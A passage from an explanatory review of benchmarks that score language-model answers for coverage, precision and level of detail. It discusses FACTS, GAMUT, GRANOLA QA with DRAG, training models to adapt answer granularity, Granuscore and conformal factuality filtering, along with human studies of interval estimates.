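The rule lowered average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Only the top two models changed places, and the gap between them was within the margin of error before and after.

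This small effect doesn't prove that thin answers were rare. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges reject it, a rule Jacovi and colleagues chose to catch only the worst cases. On a test set with known labels, the individual judges apparently missed 63% to 81% of the ineligible answers, and requiring agreement can only raise that share. The rule also sets only a minimum, so an answer that barely addresses the request gets the same credit as a thorough one, which has more claims that could fail. The 2025 version keeps the rule with two newer judges.

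### Where rankings change among newer models

The image-question part of the FACTS suite grades coverage separately from accuracy. People wrote a list of essential and non-essential facts for each of about 1,500 questions. An answer passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on accuracy if it doesn't contradict the list, common knowledge or the image.

GPT-5 mini ranked first on avoiding contradictions, with 65.1% of its answers passing that check, but eighth of 15 models on coverage. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on coverage, at 68.4%, and sixth on avoiding contradictions. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a difference between families, with Gemini models leaning toward coverage and GPT models toward precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest share of answers that passed both checks, 46.9%, but the top few models are roughly tied because the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage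 points.

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) looked for a subject where the list of facts could be complete. Models received Formula 1 timing data and had to explain a team's strategy, such as when a driver stopped for new tires. A program derived the checkable facts from the data, including the laps of the stops, the tire types and the finishing position. The next table shows results for about 200 cases in each language. "Combined" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

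| Model | English, precision | English, recall | English, combined | Portuguese, precision | Portuguese, recall | Portuguese, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 73.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 46.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 52.8% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 51.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 46.9% | 59.8% | 85.5% | 48.3% | 61.7% |
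| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.0% | 42.0% | 55.5% | 85.0% | 49.3% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% | 76.3% | 79.0% | 85.5% | 49.5% | 62.7% |

Grok 4.3, which the study's summary calls the most precise model, has the lowest combined score for precision and coverage in Portuguese but the highest in English. The summary mentions only the last-place ranking, and the five lowest Portuguese scores are within four points of one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a clearer reversal in Portuguese, with the lowest precision but by far the highest combined score. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved from last on precision to third overall. A content filter blocked about a third of the English requests to Grok and DeepSeek, so the English scores do not all cover the same cases.

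Santillana also tried asking the models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 60% to 47%, and Grok's fell from 84% to 27%. Santillana concludes that better prompting would not fix low coverage. But it is strange that asking for more facts produced so many fewer, and Santillana warns that failed extractions can silently count as zeros, an error that briefly reversed a ranking earlier in the project. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

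Repeating the test with weather forecasts gave another reversal. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models, 86.4%, and the highest combined score, 85.7%. The other four models had combined scores between 63% and 66%.

It is also easy to train a model to cover a complete list of facts. Santillana fine-tuned several small models on template sentences that state the listed facts, and even one with a billion parameters reached a combined score of 98%. That model had learned what the list contained, but its score doesn't show that it had learned to explain strategy.

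The largest recent comparison is GAMUT, from Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. It has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it, each with a checklist averaging 15 items. An LLM judge marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of items with each mark, the score is:

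(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) ÷ (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets six of ten items and omits the rest scores 0.60, while one that meets eight and contradicts two scores 0.33, so guessing is risky. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores at three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The fourth column of the next table is the number of contradicted items divided by the number of items the model addressed, so items it skipped don't affect this measure of accuracy. The last column is the model's score when the question names its subject and includes no image.

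| Model | Score | Items missing | Items contradicted | Contradicted, of items addressed | Score, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 32.6% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 62.1% |
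| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 43.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 56.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest items but came third overall because it omitted more than the two models above it. With text alone, it came fifth, behind its predecessor. GPT-4o contradicted the second-fewest items but came eighth of 14. Much of its apparent accuracy came from addressing few items, since its contradiction rate on those items was unremarkable. Every model in the table omitted far more items than it contradicted.

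When the team rewrote the questions to name the subject, they dropped the checklist item for identifying it, because every answer would have met it. As with the MINE test for knowledge graphs, a false claim that contradicts no listed item doesn't lower the score, so GAMUT can't replace a check of everything the answer asserts.

The ranking may favor Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first and also drafted the questions and checklists. People revised the drafts, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced an identical ranking as judge. But both judges used the same checklists, so their agreement rules out a bias in grading but not in the content of the checklists.

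### Good answers that nobody anticipated

Measuring recall against any list can penalize a good answer for using facts that the list's writers didn't think of. A biography of Collins might leave out half the listed facts but include equally interesting ones from his memoirs. Those facts would count as correct when measuring precision but would not raise recall.

This objection is strongest for questions with many acceptable answers. Liu and colleagues accepted it for questions such as "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?" and removed them because no list could be complete. Removing them makes the remaining scores fairer but excludes a common kind of question.

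Chen and colleagues kept such questions but changed what the checklist requires. For a question about dishes that use an ingredient, the checklist might name seven dishes and require any two, with extra credit for more. An answer that picks two unusual dishes from the seven then meets the requirement. A valid dish outside the seven still earns nothing, so an answer that names only such dishes fails. About 86% of GAMUT's questions have at least one such flexible list.

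A longer list of accounts helps only if its sources differ. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 model configurations on questions with more than one verified account of the facts. The first model in its comparison gave every account for 52.4% of the questions. Choosing the best answer to each question from all 32 configurations raised this to 81.2%. For the other 206 questions, no configuration gave every account, and the less common accounts were the most likely to be missing. A list compiled from those models' answers would lack the same accounts, so a person who supplied one would get no credit for it when scored against the list.

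The objection weakens absolute scores more than comparisons between models. Readers don't need every fact from several human answers, so a recall of 17% on FactRBench's Reddit questions does not mean that an answer omitted 83% of what a reader needed. If two models are scored against the same list, leaving facts off it should lower both scores by about the same amount, unless one model helped write the list or tends to choose the same kinds of facts as its author. Benchmark developers could reduce the problem by having people review the correct claims missing from the list, adding the ones that belong there, and rescoring every model.

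## Experiments on how much detail people and models give

An answer can cover every fact in a checklist and still be vague about each one. "Born in the nineteenth century" covers Albert Einstein's date of birth, but gives much less information than "born on 14 March 1879". An answer's level of detail is called its granularity. Researchers can study this kind of vagueness closely because they can make an answer less detailed in known steps while keeping it true.

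### Readers who prefer a near miss

An accuracy score ranks a range that contains the true number above one that doesn't, however wide the range is. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) tested in three studies whether people rank estimates the same way. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes a question from the third study, about how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants compared "140 to 150" with "50 to 300", knowing that the answer was 159. About 90% preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one was correct.

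The two researchers explain this as a trade-off between informativeness and relative error. Relative error is the distance from the middle of the range to the true value, divided by the width of the range. It is 14/10, or 1.4, for the narrow estimate and 16/250, or 0.06, for the wide one. The wide estimate is much more accurate by this measure, but it is 25 times as wide, and most readers cared more about the width.

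The example shows only that readers forgive a near miss, because the middles of the two ranges, 145 and 175, are about equally far from 159. Readers also knew the true value, so the wrong estimate could not mislead them. Wide ranges may do better in other settings. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that they "may in retrospect appear as better forecasts" because they fit many outcomes.

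People who write estimates also favor detail. In the 1997 paper, 43 students gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but only 43% of the ranges contained the truth. A typical student would have needed ranges about 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another 44 students answered as if a friend had asked, and their ranges were about as wide as the first group's. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener appreciates detail immediately but usually discovers errors later, which rewards people for being too specific.

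### How people choose between a narrow and a wide answer

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, gave students 40 questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow range or exact value and once with a range about five times as wide. They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which answer to give. In the second experiment, a new group also rated their confidence in each answer.

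| Result | Experiment 1 (40 students) | Experiment 2 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow answers that were correct | 32% | 28% |
| Wide answers that were correct | 75% | 65% |
| Questions where students chose the narrow answer | 41% | 30% |
| Chosen answers that were correct | 59% | 55% |
| Narrow answers correct, where students chose them | 50% | 55% |
| Narrow answers correct, where students chose the wide one | 21% | 21% |

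In the first experiment, students gave up 16 points of accuracy to be more specific. If they had cared only about being right, they would have chosen the wide answer nearly every time.

They also chose well which questions to answer narrowly, but this barely raised their accuracy. They got 59% of their answers right, compared with about 57% if they had given the narrow answer to a random 41% of the questions. Choosing well mainly made their answers more informative, because they gave a correct narrow answer to about 20% of the questions, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random.

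Students' confidence in the narrow answer was the best predictor of whether they gave it, which fits a simple rule of giving the narrow answer whenever confidence passes some cutoff. But the students were overconfident. They rated narrow answers 45% likely to be right on average, when 28% were, and even the narrow answers they called certain were right only 69% of the time. Someone who follows this rule while overconfident will give too much detail.

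These experiments offered only two widths per question, and the committee was imaginary. Goldsmith and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have used both widths because they thought the researchers expected it.

When people know very little, any range wide enough to be likely to contain the right answer is too wide to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave answers that fell short of their own standard of confidence, even when they could make the range as wide as they liked. Where the test allowed it, they could avoid this by answering "don't know".

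### Accepting answers at several levels

Tests of language models usually accept only the most specific answer. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced GRANOLA QA, which accepts coarser answers but gives them less credit. It uses 12,452 questions from an existing test and adds coarser versions of each answer, written by a language model. For example, the accepted answers to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

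An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list. Its informativeness depends on its position *i* in the list, counting from the most specific:

informativeness = exp(−*λ*(*i* − 1))

A wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If *λ* is 0.5, the three answers about Lewis score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. If *λ* is 0, every correct answer scores 1, however vague. The evaluator has to choose *λ*, just like the boldness setting in Levi's trade-off between truth and content.

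An answer's position in its list is a crude guide to how informative it is. The list for one question about a singer's record label has only two entries, the label's name and "a music label". The second entry gets the same score as "Essex", although it only repeats the question. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it with the subject's name blanked out of the question, such as "Earth" for where a person was born. In a sample they checked by hand, 6% of cases failed this test.

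The team also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to make models answer less specifically when they are unsure. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the replies, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958. All three were wrong, but combining them gives the correct year, 1958.

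The study's summary attributes a gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy to DRAG. That figure is the difference between marking DRAG's answers against only the most specific answer and marking the same answers against the whole list. Ordinary answers gain only about 5 points when marked against the whole list, because models seldom give coarse answers on their own.

Compared with ordinary answers from PaLM 2-M, a Google model, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Correct but coarse answers rose from about 5% to 20%, and 7% of replies became "I don't know". By subtraction, correct answers at the most specific level fell from about 45% to 37%.

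DRAG therefore lost about 8 specific correct answers per hundred questions and gained about 15 coarse ones. If all the coarse answers were second on their lists, total informativeness would rise as long as second place had a weight above about 0.53. It did rise with the team's weights. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors by a similar amount but left about 20% of questions unanswered.

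DRAG's accuracy also held up for obscure subjects when coarse answers counted as correct. This may be because models know something general about obscure people, but coarse answers are also easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues note, a model could answer "Russia" just because a name sounds Russian.

### Training models to match detail to confidence

DRAG needs many replies to each question. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models to give a suitably coarse answer in a single reply. They asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born and died, and used the most specific value that at least 16 replies supported as the training answer. If the replies were usable but no value had enough support, the training answer was "I don't know". They also added a small set of GRANOLA questions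 on other subjects to the training data.

Before training, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the film director David Lean's date of death as 20 April 1991, when the correct date was 16 April. All 20 of its replies had the same month, and after training it gave just "April 1991", which is correct. But the replies can also agree on a wrong answer. All 20 gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893, and the trained model repeated the error.

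The study's utility score measures how far an answer narrows the possibilities, on the same logarithmic scale as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf. For dates, it assumes that the reader starts with a window of 1,000 years. A correct answer that narrows this to *w* years earns:

log(1,000 ÷ *w*) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ (1/365))

A wrong answer earns −1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and would earn *G* if it were, its expected score is *pG* − (1 − *p*). This is higher than the score for "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *G*).

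| Level of answer | Score if correct | Chance of being right needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |

The score discourages vague guesses more than specific ones, because a vague answer gains little when it is right but loses as much as a specific one when it is wrong.

The next table gives accuracy and average utility on questions about dates. For the "fixed level" baseline, the researchers reduced any answer more detailed than a set level to that level. They chose the level afterwards to maximize utility, which meant the century for LFM and the year for the other models.

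| Method | LFM 1.2B | Ministral 3B | Qwen 9B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.8%, −0.74 | 38.4%, −0.24 | 61.0%, 0.20 | 50.0%, −0.03 |
| Prompt to say "IDK" if unsure | 14.8%, −0.71 | 39.6%, −0.20 | 60.1%, 0.20 | 53.5%, 0.12 |
| Prompt to be coarser if unsure | 13.8%, −0.74 | 39.3%, −0.20 | 62.3%, 0.22 | 56.9%, 0.07 |
| DRAG | 9.4%, −0.36 | 23.3%, −0.33 | 71.4%, 0.36 | 62.9%, 0.20 |
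| Fixed level | 87.1%, 0.03 | 74.5%, 0.15 | 84.0%, 0.29 | 83.3%, 0.30 |
| Trained model | 56.0%, 0.03 | 69.5%, 0.30 | 70.1%, 0.38 | 62.6%, 0.16 |

LFM's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 87.1% when its answers gave only the century. This is the highest accuracy in the table, but the utility of these answers is barely higher than that of answering "I don't know" to every question.

Training improved utility on dates for all four models, but it clearly beat the fixed level only for Ministral. The differences for LFM and Qwen could be due to chance, and Gemma did clearly worse with training than with a fixed level.

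The results also depend on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored wrong answers as 0 instead of −1, training lowered the score on places for all four models, and Ministral's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. With the −1 penalty, the smaller models had gained on places by avoiding errors, but they also lost some informative correct answers.

In a further test on new kinds of questions, the researchers ranked any correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above any wrong answer. If two answers were both correct, the more specific one won. They then compared the trained models with a stock reply for each kind of question, such as that a book "was written by an author". The stock replies won 48% to 64% of the comparisons and lost 32% to 34%. Because this ranking rewards detail only when both answers are correct, a stock reply can still win by never being wrong.

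### Measuring granularity without a reference answer

GRANOLA's informativeness score needs a prepared list of answers, and the utility score needs a known hierarchy such as day, month and year. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) estimates granularity from the text alone. It uses a model that places general concepts near the center of a mathematical space and specific ones farther out. A phrase's distance from the center is combined with comparisons to 999 fixed reference entities to give a score from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.3, while "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 81.6.

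Granuscore correctly ordered pairs of GRANOLA answers with different levels of detail 83.8% of the time, or 89.0% when both answered the same question. GPT-4.1 mini scored 76.8% and 81.6%. Granuscore did less well on whole sentences. Ellinger and Groh compared it with human judgments of 162 pairs of answers, and it matched 58% of them. Word count matched 64%, and the language model GPT-6 Luna matched 75%.

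Granuscore doesn't measure whether a statement is true. Across the models that Ellinger and colleagues tested, wrong answers were slightly more specific than correct ones, with average scores of 66.0 and 69.6. This is partly because the questions models got wrong tended to need more specific answers.

The score also doesn't measure what a reader learns. "San Diego is in California" names two specific places, so it should count as fairly fine-grained, but many readers already know it. For longer texts, the software leaves out the coarsest fifth of the sentences, so a small amount of vague padding would hardly affect the result.

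### Deleting claims until the rest are safe

A system can make a long answer less likely to contain errors by deleting doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality (2024) does this with a statistical guarantee. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, note that this filtering, done after the model has written its answer, can take a lot of computing and make the text less fluent.

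In a simple version, the method works as follows:

1. A developer collects answers to *n* sample questions, splits them into claims, gives each claim a confidence score and checks which claims are true.
2. For each answer, the developer records the highest confidence score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
3. The developer sorts these *n* numbers from lowest to highest. To allow errors in a share *α* of answers, the cutoff is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
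4. For each new answer, the program deletes every claim whose confidence is not above the cutoff.

If the new questions resemble the sample questions, a filtered answer has at least a 1 − *α* chance of containing no false claims. This guarantee holds on average across questions, so answers on a difficult subject may contain false claims more often.

Suppose a developer has nine sample answers with recorded numbers of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. The cutoff for an 80% guarantee is the eighth number, 0.8, and the cutoff for a 90% guarantee is the ninth, 0.95. The formula requires a tenth number for a 95% guarantee, which doesn't exist, so the developer can keep that guarantee only by deleting every claim.

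An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims and the guarantee sets no minimum for how much must remain. TruthfulQA similarly grades a refusal as true. The filter is also likely to keep obvious claims, since a model is usually confident about them. How much useful text remains depends on the confidence scores. If false claims usually get low scores, the filter can remove them without losing many true ones.

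Gong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to filter its own claims to meet a factuality target given in the prompt as a percentage. To make the training data, they had the model write biographies, estimate its confidence in each claim and delete the least certain claims until Wikipedia supported the target percentage of those left. The table gives the share of 183 test biographies that met each target.

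| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Percentage in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Percentage in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but most biographies still missed the target. At the 80% target, the improvement over an ordinary request was about five biographies. Any biography with no errors meets all three targets, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%. The stricter request presumably led the model to write less, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

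The study also plots factual precision against informativeness. With the same prompts, the trained model's curve lies slightly above the untrained model's, most clearly at high precision. At about 90% precision, the trained model included more claims on average. When asked for 100% precision, it could still produce a biography, whereas the untrained model would have had to delete almost everything.

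The study defines informativeness in two ways, so it is unclear how much more a reader would learn. In the introduction, it is the number of supported claims, adjusted for length, but in the methods section, it is the number of all claims, "whether correct or not". Obvious, repeated and even false claims therefore make a biography count as more informative under the second definition.

Deletion can also discard more than necessary. If a model is unsure of the day someone was born but sure of the year, deleting the claim removes the year too, unless the splitter made it a separate claim. Ellinger and Groh mention two other methods from 2026 that replace doubtful claims in long answers with less specific ones.

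### When a coarse answer is the right one

Whether the same words are cautious or evasive can depend on the writer. The table below lists invented chances that two models are right about Einstein's birth, and the expected utility of each answer under Ellinger and Groh's score.

| Answer | Unsure model, chance of being right | Unsure model, expected score | Well-informed model, chance of being right | Well-informed model, expected score |
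|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 40% | −0.20 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Year | 90% | 0.39 | 99% | 0.52 |
| Century | 99% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.18 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The unsure model's best answer is "1879." If the well-informed model gives the same answer, the reader misses a date the model could have supplied. Scoring on accuracy alone favors answering with the century in both cases.

Under this score, a full date is better than a year if its chance of being right is more than 77% of the year's chance. The right level of detail also depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the threshold would rise to 88%, so a careful writer would more often give only the year.

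An evaluator therefore can't tell from one coarse answer whether it is evasive. Asking the model for the full date several times helps. If the replies agree on 14 March 1879, the answer "the nineteenth century" was evasive. If they agree only on the year, "1879" was a reasonable answer. Consistent replies show the model's confidence but can still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs to check the date.

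Comparing answers across many questions can also help distinguish caution from evasion, because a cautious system should give coarser answers where it is less sure, while an evasive one may give coarse answers everywhere. Ellinger and Groh compared the questions each model had been least and most confident about before training. The odds that training had made an answer coarser were 1.3 to 11.3 times as high for the low-confidence questions as for the high-confidence ones, depending on the model, test and measure. This suggests that the models had learned at least some caution.

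How much detail a reply needs also depends on the reader's purpose. A year is precise enough for someone who wants to know whether Einstein lived through the First World War, but an inflation forecast of 2% to 20% is little help in choosing a mortgage. A reply that repeats the question, such as answering "Who wrote the book?" with "an author", is no help for any purpose. "I don't know" is better, because the reader at least knows to look elsewhere.
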